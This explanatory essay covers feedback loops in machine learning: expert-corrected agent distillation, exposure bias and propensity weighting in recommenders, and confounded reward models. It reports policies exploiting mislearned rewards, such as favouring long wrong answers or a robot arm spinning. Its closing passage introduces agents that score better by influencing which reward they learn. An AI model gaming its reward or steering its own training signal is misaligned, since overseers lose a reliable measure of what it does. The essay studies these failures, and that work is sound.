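Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stay closer to the original algorithm. At every turn, either the student or the expert acts, chosen by a weighted coin flip. In both cases, the expert gives the action it would take, and the student trains on that action.

When the student acts, the expert's answer becomes a training label but is not added to the record. Ortega and colleagues used the same counterfactual teaching in the bandit. The main difference is that here the expert also takes some turns itself, and those actions do enter the record. In the bandit, this would have revealed the expert's hidden knowledge. It does less harm here because the expert works from the same files and messages as the student.

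Training takes five rounds with 512 problems each. The expert takes all the turns in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% from then on. So the student never takes more than 40% of the turns, and the chance that it takes any given five in a row is about 1%. Long detours like the 29 turns of rereading hardly ever occur in these data. Li and colleagues also tested a version in which the student starts and the expert finishes, as in Lauffer's method, except that the expert also labels the student's turns.

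### Who supplies the context and who supplies the label

Li and colleagues compare their method with three common ways to train an agent. *Supervised fine-tuning*, which is behaviour cloning for language models, further trains the student to reproduce chosen example outputs, here the expert's successful runs. In reinforcement learning, the student learns from its own attempts, but a run of a hundred turns may show only whether the tests passed.

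*On-policy distillation* also lets the student do all the work, but the expert then judges every token, or piece of text, that it wrote. In the form that *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the most common, each token gets the weight

log(expert's probability of the token / student's probability of the token).

If the student gave a file name a probability of 0.2 and the expert would have given it 0.8, the weight is log 4, or about 1.4, and the student becomes more likely to write that name. If the two probabilities are swapped, the weight is −1.4 and the student becomes less likely to write it.

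This is far more informative than one test result per run, but in this form the expert can score only what the student wrote, so it can't reward a correct command that the student never tries. The method also needs the expert's probabilities, which most commercial services don't reveal. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out that an expert whose probabilities are hidden can still supply corrections, critiques and preferences.

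The methods differ in which model writes the record that the student learns from (the context), which model writes the next action (the label), and how much each label counts.

| Method | Context | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Expert | Expert | Equal |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | Student | Depends on the run's score |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Student | Depends on the expert's probability |
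| Expert corrections (Lauffer and colleagues) | Student, then expert | Expert, after the switch | Equal |
| Alternating turns (Li and colleagues) | Both | Expert, at every turn | Equal |

Supervised fine-tuning exposes the student to covariate shift. Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation use the right contexts, but the labels are only as good as the student's own attempts. The last two methods combine contexts the student helped write with actions the expert chose.

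Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 students, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The expert was a coding model from the same family with 30 billion parameters.

| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, expert finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
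| Alternating turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Alternating turns beat the best of the three common methods, on-policy distillation, by 3.9 points for the 4B student and 3.6 for the 8B student. The scores cover 466 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, because the others wouldn't run on the researchers' system. The leads therefore amount to only about 18 and 17 problems, and Li and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. The methods rank in the same order for both students, though, which makes the result somewhat more credible.

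These scores are useful for comparing training methods on small models, but they are far below the best available. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved about 79% of the problems and GPT-5.6 Sol about 84% on subsets of the same benchmark.

The comparison isn't perfectly even because the methods used different training data. Supervised fine-tuning used 684 runs that had passed the tests, while the alternating method used up to 2,560 runs that only had to end in a valid submission. When Li and colleagues matched the amount of training data for the 4B student, alternating turns still reached 26% on a set of 100 problems, while supervised fine-tuning never exceeded 20%. Reinforcement learning used a separate set of 293 problems, so its poor result is weak evidence of how it would perform on a larger scale.

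In *SWE-OPD* (2026), on-policy distillation also raised a 9B student's score from 35.9% to 39.4% on SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark. The three repeated runs by Hou and colleagues also support using mixed contexts. They had the student start and the expert finish, kept the student's turns as context only, and then applied distillation to single turns. With models from the Qwen3.5 family, their method reached 59.5%, while the better of two versions of ordinary on-policy distillation reached 57.7%. Their method also selected the most instructive turns and skipped those where the expert was unsure, so the mixed contexts explain only part of the gain.

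Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) ran a more direct test in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*. They point out that context also builds up within an action, because each token follows the tokens already written. An expert can write a whole action after the student's record, or judge an action the student has partly written. Their expert was a copy of the student with extra written advice about the task, so the two didn't differ in size or ability. They trained three models on four kinds of task, including online shopping and household chores in a simulated home.

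Training on the student's own records, followed by actions that the expert wrote in full, gave the highest success rate in 10 of 12 settings. Training on records and actions that both came from the student gave the lowest rate in all 12. Between 83% and 85% of the student's records contained an earlier uncorrected error, compared with 14% to 19% of the expert's, so the student's records offered many more chances to teach recovery. But an expert that has to complete a half-written command often can't replace it with a better one. For one model, keeping the student's reasoning and half of its command cut the share of appropriate continuations from 80.2% to 56.2%.

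### An expert that doesn't know who wrote the record

Lauffer and colleagues never tell the expert that the student took the earlier turns, and they convert those turns to the expert's own format. The expert may therefore treat the student's actions as its own and draw conclusions that would hold only if it had taken them.

Suppose that when the expert chooses a file to edit, the fault is in that file 90% of the time, but the student picks the right file only half the time. If the expert mistakes the student's edit for its own, it will be 90% confident in a choice that is right only half the time. The bandit model makes the same error, but here the error affects the model that provides the corrections. An expert that made perfect use of the record could avoid it, because the record shows what the student knew when it made the edit. A more limited expert may instead treat the edit itself as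 evidence that the fault is in that file, much as the driving model relied on the brake light.

Filtering by test results gives some protection against an expert that trusts the student too much. In the first round of data collection for the 32B student, 62.3% of the corrected runs passed. The researchers discarded the rest, including any in which the expert followed the student's mistake to the end. Too much trust therefore mostly reduces the amount of data, though it may still waste turns in the runs that pass. On-policy distillation and the method of Li and colleagues lack this protection because they also use runs that fail the tests.

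An expert model that continues a student's wrong solution can repeat the student's mistake. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 4B expert took over wrong solutions to maths problems from a 1.7B student. On problems it could usually solve, the expert was right 82% of the time when it started from scratch and 29% of the time when it took over near the end. When it took over that late and failed, it gave the student's exact wrong answer half the time. Length alone doesn't explain the drop, since the expert was right at least 93% of the time when it continued correct solutions.

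Yet the same expert could recognise errors when asked to criticise the solution instead of continuing it. Between 73% and 81% of the errors it pointed out were real, and this share hardly depended on how badly it did at continuing. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) warns that in on-policy distillation, an expert judging text after a mistake can't directly correct that mistake and may reinforce it. The students in that study came to agree more with the expert while their accuracy fell.

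In the maths results, the expert may have mistaken the student's work for its own, or it may have continued whatever kind of text it saw, as the models did with the running totals full of errors. Ganz and colleagues come closer to separating the two explanations. They let a weaker coding model start on SWE-bench Verified problems and then switched to a stronger one. They always kept the weaker model's edits to the code, but varied the information the stronger model received about the earlier work.

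| What the stronger model received | Claude models | GPT-5.6 models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the weaker model did all the work) | 60.7% | 58.7% |
| Full record, no notice of the switch | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| Weaker model's summary, with a notice | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| No record, only a notice | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| A fresh start on the original problem | 79.2% | 83.7% |

The notice said that a previous agent had worked on the task. With the full record and no notice, as in Lauffer's method, the stronger models closed less than half of the gap between the weaker model's score and their own. With the notice and no record, the share was 64% for Claude and 84% for GPT-5.6.

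That comparison changes two things at once, but the summary helps separate them because it also came with a notice that someone else had done the work. For GPT-5.6, the summary was barely better than the full record, so the notice was apparently not enough while the weaker model's conclusions were still included. For Claude, the summary brought most of the improvement, so the notice or the shorter text may have mattered more there. Each condition had only one run per problem. The weaker model's record doesn't always hurt performance. In a web-search task, the stronger GPT-5.6 model received the full record without a notice and still made up 96% of the difference, probably because it could use the search results in the record.

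None of these studies gave the expert both the full record and a notice about who wrote it, which is the obvious next test. A notice alone may do little, since in tests by Khullar and colleagues, a text's place in the conversation mattered far more than a statement about who had written it. Presenting the student's turns to the expert as a document by someone else might work better.

The student's training data should still show those turns in the usual format and without the notice, because that is how the student will see its own work when it acts alone. Similarly, in the maths study, the expert could see a critique while it judged the student's revised solution, but the student trained on the revision without the critique. The 1.7B student scored an average of 4.57 points higher across six maths benchmarks than with ordinary on-policy distillation. The critiques also contained the correct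 answer, so the gain can't be credited to the expert's change of role alone.

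## A recommender trained on responses to its own recommendations

A *recommender* is the part of a video, music or shopping service that chooses what each person sees. When a coding agent goes wrong, a stronger model can often work out what the agent should have done, but only the person using a recommender could say whether they would have liked something else. A recommender therefore learns people's tastes from their responses, mostly clicks, viewing time and purchases.

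The recommender's log contains responses only to items it recommended. A click means someone saw the item and wanted it, but a missing click may mean only that they never saw it. Researchers call the resulting distortion *exposure bias*.

Suppose a service has 200 users, half of them comedy fans. If everyone saw a certain new comedy, 80% of the fans and 20% of the others would click on it, an average of 50%. The recommender already has a fair idea of who likes comedies, and it shows the film to 90 fans and 10 others:

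| | Fans | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Would click if they saw it | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Saw it | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clicked | 72 | 2 | 74 |

The log shows 74 clicks in 100 showings, so the film seems to appeal to 74% of users. If the company instead counts everyone who didn't click as uninterested, the figure drops to 37%. But of the 126 people who didn't click, only 26 were shown the film, and another 26 would have clicked if they had seen it. Counting everyone who didn't click as uninterested also creates a feedback loop. In the group that is shown fewer comedies, only 2 of the 100 users clicked, so their interest appears to be 2% instead of 20%, and the next version of the recommender will show them even fewer.

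The 74% figure is wrong because taste is a confounder, affecting both whether the recommender shows a person the comedy and whether they click on it. The log therefore gives P(click | shown), while the film's average appeal is P(click | do(show)), the share who would click if the service showed it to people regardless of taste. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call this *algorithmic confounding* in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. A recommender that could reliably tell fans from others would learn each group's click rate correctly from the showings alone, but real recommenders have to infer tastes from past clicks, which earlier recommendations influenced.

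### Weighting responses by their propensity

The company chose who saw the film, so it can know how likely each showing was. This probability is the *propensity*, here 0.9 for a fan and 0.1 for anyone else. Each fan who saw the film stands for 1/0.9, or about 1.1, fans, and each of the others stands for ten people. The 72 clicks by fans then represent 80 clicks, the 2 clicks by others represent 20, and the estimate for all users is

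(72/0.9 + 2/0.1) / 200 = 0.5,

which is the true average. The general formula for *inverse-propensity weighting* with N users is

estimated average response = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ / pᵢ,

where the sum covers the users who saw the item, yᵢ is user i's response (1 for a click, 0 for none) and pᵢ is the propensity. User i enters the sum with probability pᵢ and then counts 1/pᵢ times, so the average contribution is pᵢ × yᵢ/pᵢ = yᵢ. The estimate is therefore right on average, however lopsided the showings were.

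The same formula can measure how good a recommender's predictions are, with the prediction error in place of the click. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues tested this on film ratings in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016). They filled in the gaps in a real data set so that they knew every rating, then hid about 95% of them, low ratings more often than high ones. One set of predictions gave five stars to some films rated one, and another gave five stars to some films rated four. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, but the errors on the visible ratings alone were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look far better. Weighting the visible ratings recovered both true values.

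Weights also help in training. Schnabel and colleagues trained a rating model with and without weights on Yahoo users' ratings of songs they had picked themselves, then tested both versions on ratings of randomly drawn songs. Weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. In a mock online shop for coats, it cut the error only from 1.202 to 1.093. Part of the larger gain may come from extra information, because the researchers used some of the random song ratings to estimate the propensities. In both cases, people had mostly selected the items themselves, so the results support the method but don't show how it performs when a recommender trains on responses to its own recommendations.

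### Unknown, small and zero propensities

Without the right propensities, the correction fails. If the company kept no record of them and assumes 0.5 for everyone, the formula gives (72/0.5 + 2/0.5)/200 = 0.74, the uncorrected figure. Rough estimates can still be useful, and in Schnabel and colleagues' tests they never did worse than no weighting. But the 2020 survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* listed evaluating propensities for exposure bias as an open problem.

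Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) faced this problem when they added weights to one of YouTube's recommenders in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. Several systems supply videos to the same page, including some that the researchers didn't control and some that always make the same choice in the same situation. The researchers therefore trained part of their network to estimate from the log how often each video appears for a given kind of user. If another system relied on information that wasn't logged, the estimate will miss some of the confounding.

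Small propensities make the estimate vary widely. Suppose the recommender shows the comedy to only one of the 100 others, a propensity of 0.01, while the fans still contribute 80 weighted clicks. If that person clicks, the estimate is (80 + 100)/200 = 0.9, and if not, it is 80/200 = 0.4. The first result occurs 20% of the time, so the average over many repetitions is still 0.5, but any single estimate is either 0.4 too high or 0.1 too low.

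Engineers therefore often cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biased. With the original two clicks and a cap of 5, the estimate would be (80 + 2 × 5)/200 = 0.45. Chen and colleagues used a cap of about 20 at YouTube. When they raised it to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%, and they suspect the policy had started to overfit to a few videos that had done well by chance.

If only fans see the comedy, everyone else has a propensity of zero, and no weight can make up for their missing responses. The formula would give an average of 0.4, as if none of them would click, but the log is consistent with any average between 0.4 and 0.9. A longer log wouldn't narrow this range. A recommender that always shows its highest-scoring items gives every item a propensity of 0 or 1, so reweighting has no effect. Similarly, people who compare a chatbot's answers can't pick one it never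 writes.

### Random showings and what they cost

The remedy is to choose some showings at random and record the probabilities. The company then knows the propensities because it set them, and it can keep them from getting too small. But randomizing loses some clicks. If the recommender gave all 100 showings of the comedy to fans, it would get 80 clicks. Giving ten of them to other people loses six clicks, but the company learns something about the other half of its audience.

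Chen and colleagues ruled out purely random choices at YouTube because they would probably lead to inappropriate recommendations. Instead, they kept the most promising videos on the page and filled the remaining places randomly from other highly rated candidates. This caused no significant change in viewing time, but it leaves most of YouTube's videos with a propensity of zero.

To test whether the new data were useful, the researchers gave 5% of users these partly random recommendations and trained a model on their responses, together with data from the 90% of users who got the usual recommendations. They trained a comparison model on data from the same 90% and another 5% who also got the usual recommendations. Users of the first model spent 0.07% more time watching than users of the comparison model, a small but statistically significant gain.

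An ordinary trial tends to show the downside of random recommendations and miss the benefit, because both versions of the recommender train on the same pooled log. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, avoided this on a short-video platform with billions of users. They trained one model only on responses to ordinary recommendations and another only on responses to partly random ones, then used both models in the same ordinary system. Users were more satisfied with the second model, and the difference grew over three months.

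In another experiment, they divided both the users and the videos into separate groups and reserved places for new and little-watched videos in one group. About 50% more videos in that group went on to collect 10,000, a million or ten million positive responses without further help. The usual system had therefore neglected some videos that many people wanted to see.

### Retraining on the recommender's own log

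Chen and colleagues simulated a recommender with ten items, where item 1 is worth 1 point to users, item 2 is worth 2, and so on. The old policy favours the worst items, showing item 1 in 18% of cases and item 10 in 2%. One round of training on its log without weights raises or lowers each item's probability in proportion to its value, as retraining on wins did in the card game of Douglas and colleagues. Items 5 and 6 become the most common, and the best item still gets less than 5% of showings. With weights, the policy learns to show only item 10.

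Repeated training can also correct the loop in this simple setting, but an item with a large head start keeps its lead for a long time. If each new policy trained only on responses to its own recommendations, without weights, item 10 would become the most common after seven rounds.

Few studies have tested remedies over repeated retraining. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 records and found 24 studies that did so, all but two of them on recommenders. Fourteen used only simulations and ten included trials with live users. The live trials covered reweighting, algorithms that deliberately try uncertain items, corrections for an item's position on the page, and limits on the advantage of popular items. Only two of the five reweighting studies were live. Seven of the ten live studies measured only performance, using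 measures such as clicks, which can rise even if the recommender's estimates of users' tastes don't become more accurate.

The YouTube study is one of the two live tests of reweighting. For several days, Chen and colleagues compared a model trained without weights with one that weighted each response by

new policy's probability of the video / old policies' probability of the video.

Both models trained continuously on events less than a day old. The weighted model drew nearly three times as large a share of its suggestions from outside the most frequently suggested videos. Its users watched 0.53% more videos, but their total viewing time didn't change significantly. This is good evidence that some videos were overrepresented in the log simply because earlier versions had suggested them often. It is weaker evidence about a closed loop, because so few users got the weighted model that almost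 all the responses in its training data came from users of the other model.

A further change brought a larger gain, increasing viewing time by 0.85%. It took into account that a YouTube page has room for many videos, whereas weights designed for a single choice push the policy towards the one best video. If the policy fills a page with 16 draws, a video with a probability of 0.2 already has a 97% chance of appearing, so there is little point in raising its probability further.

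Simulations can follow the loop for longer and keep people's tastes fixed, which nobody can do with live users. Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users, with ten new items at every step, and repeated each simulation ten times. In one condition, the recommender trained once after 50 steps and then ran for another 50. In the other, it trained after ten steps and again at each of the remaining 90. The researchers measured how much similar users' choices overlapped, compared with the overlap under a recommender given everyone's true tastes.

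When the recommenders were trained only once, users' choices became slightly more similar than the ideal, then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, every type of recommender except one that suggested items at random made choices more similar than the ideal, and the excess grew over time without making users better off. The two conditions also used different amounts of data in the first training, so retraining may not explain the whole difference. In a preliminary test, weighting made choices less similar and users better off.

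In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) trained eight kinds of recommender on the early months of real purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers. They then simulated two years of shopping with monthly retraining, running each setting five times. They measured the concentration of sales with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and near 1 when a few products take nearly all sales. With one recommender, it was 0.71 when shoppers ignored recommendations and 0.95 when they always followed them. In a parallel simulation with music listeners, recommendations changed the Gini coefficient only slightly, so the loop's effect depends heavily on the market and the recommender.

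Each shopper's purchases also became less varied over the two years, which Barlacchi and colleagues attribute to the feedback loop. But this happened at every level of reliance on recommendations, including zero, so much of the narrowing probably comes from how the simulation models unprompted choices. It draws 40% of the products a shopper considers from those they often bought before and another 40% from those popular with everyone.

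### Recommendations that change tastes

Under that rule, buying a recommended product makes a shopper more likely to buy it again unprompted. The simulation assumes that recommendations change people's habits. Chaney and colleagues instead kept tastes fixed, so that any excess similarity had to come from the recommender. Fybish and Susnjak similarly distinguish loops in which a model's decisions select its training data from loops in which they change the people it makes decisions about.

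Reweighting corrects only for how the data were selected. Suppose the ten people outside the fan group who saw the comedy all become fans. There are now 110 fans and 90 others, and the average click rate for a similar film is (110 × 0.8 + 90 × 0.2)/200 = 0.53. A correctly weighted estimate from the next log will be 53% on average. This accurately measures current tastes, but it doesn't show that the recommender caused the increase from 50%, and it can't restore the earlier tastes.

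In principle, weights could help predict how people would change under a different policy, but they would have to cover whole sequences of recommendations, with the weights for each recommendation multiplied together. If another policy would have been twice as likely to make each of twenty recommendations, that user's record would get a weight of about a million. Chen and colleagues therefore weight only the current recommendation and ignore how earlier ones changed the user's state. According to *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), the difference in how often two policies lead users into each state can't be computed in practice. Spencer and colleagues could estimate this difference for a car by running it in a simulator, but Chen and colleagues report that no simulator of YouTube's users is realistic enough.

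A live trial can show that recommendations change behaviour without showing that they change tastes. In a six-week trial, Su and colleagues found that people who got more uncertain recommendations responded positively to 1.25% more topics than the other group. They may have acquired new interests or finally seen videos on topics they already liked. To find out, researchers could show both groups the same randomly chosen videos after the trial. If their tastes hadn't changed, the two groups would respond alike. If they responded differently, the company would still have to decide whether to serve the tastes people had before or the ones its recommendations gave them.

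## Reward models trained on comparisons of the policy's own answers

Unlike a recommender, which chooses which existing films people see, a chatbot writes the items that people judge. A reward model learns from people's choices between the chatbot's answers. Later versions of the chatbot learn from the reward model's scores, so they also learn any mistakes in those scores.

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

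P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being picked. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2.2 raises it to 90%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes none of them.

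### When the correct answers are always longer

Suppose a policy answers each question twice. It writes a correct 300-word explanation when it recalls the relevant fact and a wrong 100-word guess when it doesn't. Recall is a confounder because it makes an answer both correct and long. People care only about correctness, and when they compare one answer of each type, they pick the correct one 90% of the time.

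A simple reward model might score answers by

r = a × (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) + b × (length in hundreds of words).

The comparisons show only that a + 2b = 2.2. The true solution, a = 2.2 and b = 0, fits them perfectly, but so does a = 0 and b = 1.1, which rewards only length. More comparisons of this type wouldn't separate the two, so the result depends on the training method. Many methods penalise large coefficients, and the solution with the smallest a² + b² is a = 0.44 and b = 0.88.

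| Answer | Learned score | True score | In the comparisons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words, wrong | 0.88 | 0 | Yes |
| 300 words, correct | 3.08 | 2.2 | Yes |
| 100 words, correct | 1.32 | 2.2 | No |
| 600 words, wrong | 5.28 | 0 | No |

The reward model gets the gap between the first two rows right, so it would pass a test on new comparisons from the same policy. But it adds as much reward for fifty extra words as for being correct. It predicts that 98% of people would prefer the wrong 600-word answer to the correct 100-word one, when only 10% would.

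The next policy learns to earn a high score, minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy. If c is the strength of the penalty, the best solution is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/c).

The wrong 600-word answer scores 2.2 points higher than the correct 300-word one. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the wrong answer against the correct one by nine when c = 1, and by 9⁴, or 6,561, when c = ¼. If the old policy wrote one such wrong answer for every thousand correct explanations, too few to appear in the comparisons, the new policy with c = ¼ writes more than six for every correct explanation. The same can happen with traits other than length. At OpenAI, a reward came to give higher scores to answers containing creature words.

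Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the missing condition *latent positivity*, which requires that every combination of the features that affect people's choices have some chance of appearing in the data. Strong correlations between these features cause trouble even when the condition holds. The researchers used UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers, and defined the better answer by a score that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They then trained reward models on sets of 15,000 pairs in which the two features were correlated to different degrees.

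| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the features conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The two features conflict when one answer is more truthful and the other follows the instructions better. Only such pairs show how much weight each feature should get. If the scores follow a normal distribution, half of all pairs conflict when the two scores are uncorrelated, but only 14% do when their correlation is 0.9. Across all of UltraFeedback, the correlation is 0.63.

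### Users' aims and their prompts

A misleading correlation can also come from the users. In many products, the person who judges the answers also wrote the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialised topics, get answers full of jargon, and like the jargon. A reward model trained without information about who is judging may learn that jargon suits those topics, and then give a jargon-filled answer a high score when a patient asks about the same disease.

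They studied this problem with HH-RLHF, a public data set of comparisons. One group of labellers asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. The other group tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful one, so the less harmful one counts as preferred in the data set. The original data don't show what either group would have picked on the other's prompts, but Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for these missing choices.

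These labels allowed Kobalczyk and van der Schaar to vary ρ, the probability that a prompt is of the type that matches the labeller's aim. At ρ = 0.5, aims and prompts are unrelated. At ρ = 1, every prompt matches, as in the original data. For each of six values of ρ, they trained three kinds of reward model on 30,000 comparisons. All three kinds learned from data that stated the labeller's aim but not the type of prompt:

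- The *base* model takes the aim as one more input to a single network.
- The *multihead* model first summarises the prompt and answer without using the aim, then computes a separate score for each aim.
- The *adversarial* model adds a network that tries to guess the aim from the summary. Training pushes the summary to make this guess fail, so that it drops information about the type of prompt.

| ρ | Base, mismatched prompts | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matching |
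|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

As ρ rises, accuracy improves on matching prompts and falls on mismatched ones. A developer who tests only on data collected in the usual way would see only the improvement. The adversarial design helps most when a minority of prompts are mismatched. When no prompts are mismatched, all three models do little better than guessing, and the adversarial one does worst. The adversarial design also depends on knowing each labeller's aim, which real products rarely record.

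### Robots that learned the wrong reward

The same error had already appeared in robotics. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues studied three simulated tasks: reaching a target with a jointed arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They made good and bad runs by adding varying amounts of random error to an expert program, and used each task's known true reward to decide which run in each pair was better. They trained a reward network on 52,326 such pairs, then trained a robot policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

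| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the worse policy higher than the policy trained on the true reward. The failures therefore came from the learned reward, not from poor optimisation of it.

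In the feeding task, most runs brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller *signed* distance, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. This reward correctly scores a spoon at 5 centimetres above one at 10, but it also scores a spoon at −5 above one at the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, higher speed correlated slightly with higher reward in the training runs, and the arm learned to fold up and spin.

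Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of the joints, greatly improved reaching. It didn't help with feeding, because the robot needs to know where the spoon is relative to the mouth. When the reward network lacked a relevant input, information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents, and success fell to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without that information. The network that learns the reward may therefore need information that the policy can do without.

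These pairs came from a perturbed expert, so the main experiment shows how a reward can go wrong but doesn't test what happens when the compared answers come from the policy itself.

### How the choice of answers changes the result

In the length example, some combinations were missing from the comparisons. But the mix of answers also matters when every possible answer appears. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse this for methods that train a policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. They mainly study Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). For one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers, its solution is

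new probability of answer i ∝ reference probability × e^(β × wᵢ).

The reference is the model the policy should stay close to, and β is the strength of the update. The comparisons enter through wᵢ, the average probability that answer i beats an answer drawn from the pool people compare.

Suppose answer A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. If the three are equally common in the pool, A's average win rate against the pool is 0.57 and B's is 0.62. With a uniform reference policy, IPO then makes B the most likely answer, although A beats both others. IPO ranks A first only if C makes up less than about 22% of the pool. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever one answer beats all the others, there is some pool for which IPO ranks it first, but no single pool does this for every set of preferences.

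The ranking doesn't depend on the pool if preferences are *strongly transitive*. That is, the answers can be ordered so that whenever i is above j and j is above k, i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. Preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry formula meet this condition.

Even then, the pool affects how far apart the probabilities are. If the pool shifts towards the better answers, the gap between i and a lower-ranked j widens, provided i's lead over j tends to be larger against strong answers. More exactly, for every m, i's average lead over j against the top m answers must be at least as large as its average lead against all of them. Policies that have already improved produce more good answers, so comparing their own answers tends to make the next policy less varied.

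Chen and colleagues prove that Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a related method that uses the Bradley-Terry formula, gives the same result for every pool if and only if people's preferences follow that formula exactly. The preferences in the three-answer example don't, since the formula would require A to beat C about 97% of the time. The theorem also requires every answer to have some chance of appearing in the pool. The length example's preferences fit the formula, but it fails this second condition because two types of answer are missing from the pool.

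### Repeated rounds of training

The trained policy often supplies the answers for the next round of comparisons, and it may also become the next reference model. Chen and colleagues describe this with two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, λ, is the share of answers that come from the current policy, with the rest coming from a fixed source. The second, α, measures how closely the reference follows the current policy. The reference never changes when α = 0, and the current policy replaces it each round when α = 1.

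If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, the answers' average win rates differ by 0.1 for any pool. With β = 5, each round multiplies the reference odds of A by e^0.5, or about 1.65. If the reference always gives A and B equal probability, the policy gives A 62% of the time, however many rounds it trains. If each new policy becomes the next reference, the factors multiply, and after ten rounds A's share is 99.3%, so B has almost disappeared even though 40% of people still prefer it. With α = 0.9, A's share approaches the same 99.3% more slowly.

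Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for strongly transitive preferences, with the added condition that each answer beats at least one opponent more often than the next answer in the ranking does. With α = 1, the policy ends up always giving the top answer. With α and λ below 1, the top answer's share eventually reaches at least

1 − 1 / (e^(βλδ / (2(1 − α))) − 1).

δ is the smallest gap between neighbours in the ranking, measured in average win rate against the fixed part of the pool, multiplied by 1 − λ. The paper warns against strong updates, a heavily self-referential model and comparisons drawn mostly from the current policy. In the two-answer example, λ makes no difference, so the moving reference can be enough by itself.

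If preferences run in a circle, the policy may never settle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability ½ + a. If the fixed reference and the fixed part of the pool treat the three answers equally, an even split between them reproduces itself. But when

α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1,

a policy that starts close to the even split keeps circling around it. With a = 0.3, α = 0.5 and all comparisons drawn from the current policy, this happens when β is above 5.

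For any preferences, the policy converges to a single result from every starting point if

α + (βλ/2) × ‖P − ½‖ < 1.

P is the table of win probabilities, and ‖P − ½‖ is the largest factor by which the table of winning margins, P − ½, can stretch a vector. In the circular example this factor is about 0.52, so convergence is guaranteed for β below about 1.9. Weaker updates, more comparisons from a fixed source and a more stable reference all make the condition easier to meet.

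The experiments apply these update rules to preference tables, without training any language models. Chen and colleagues started from HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers on several qualities. They took four answers per prompt, picked a quality at random for each pair, and converted the difference in ratings into a win probability. This gave 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Over 3,000 rounds, higher values of α or βλ led to larger oscillations on the tables with cycles and more concentrated policies on the strongly transitive ones.

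The results agree with the theory, but they can't show how common cycles are among real users. Judging each pair by a different quality can create a cycle that no single person's preferences contain. Training a real language model on one prompt also affects its answers to others, which the theory leaves out.

### Agents that influence the reward they learn

In the cases so far, the policy has changed its own training signal as a side effect. An agent that maximises whatever reward it eventually learns can also score better by influencing which reward it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to aim for. The parent's answer decides the career, and the child can earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" but only 1 if it is "doctor".

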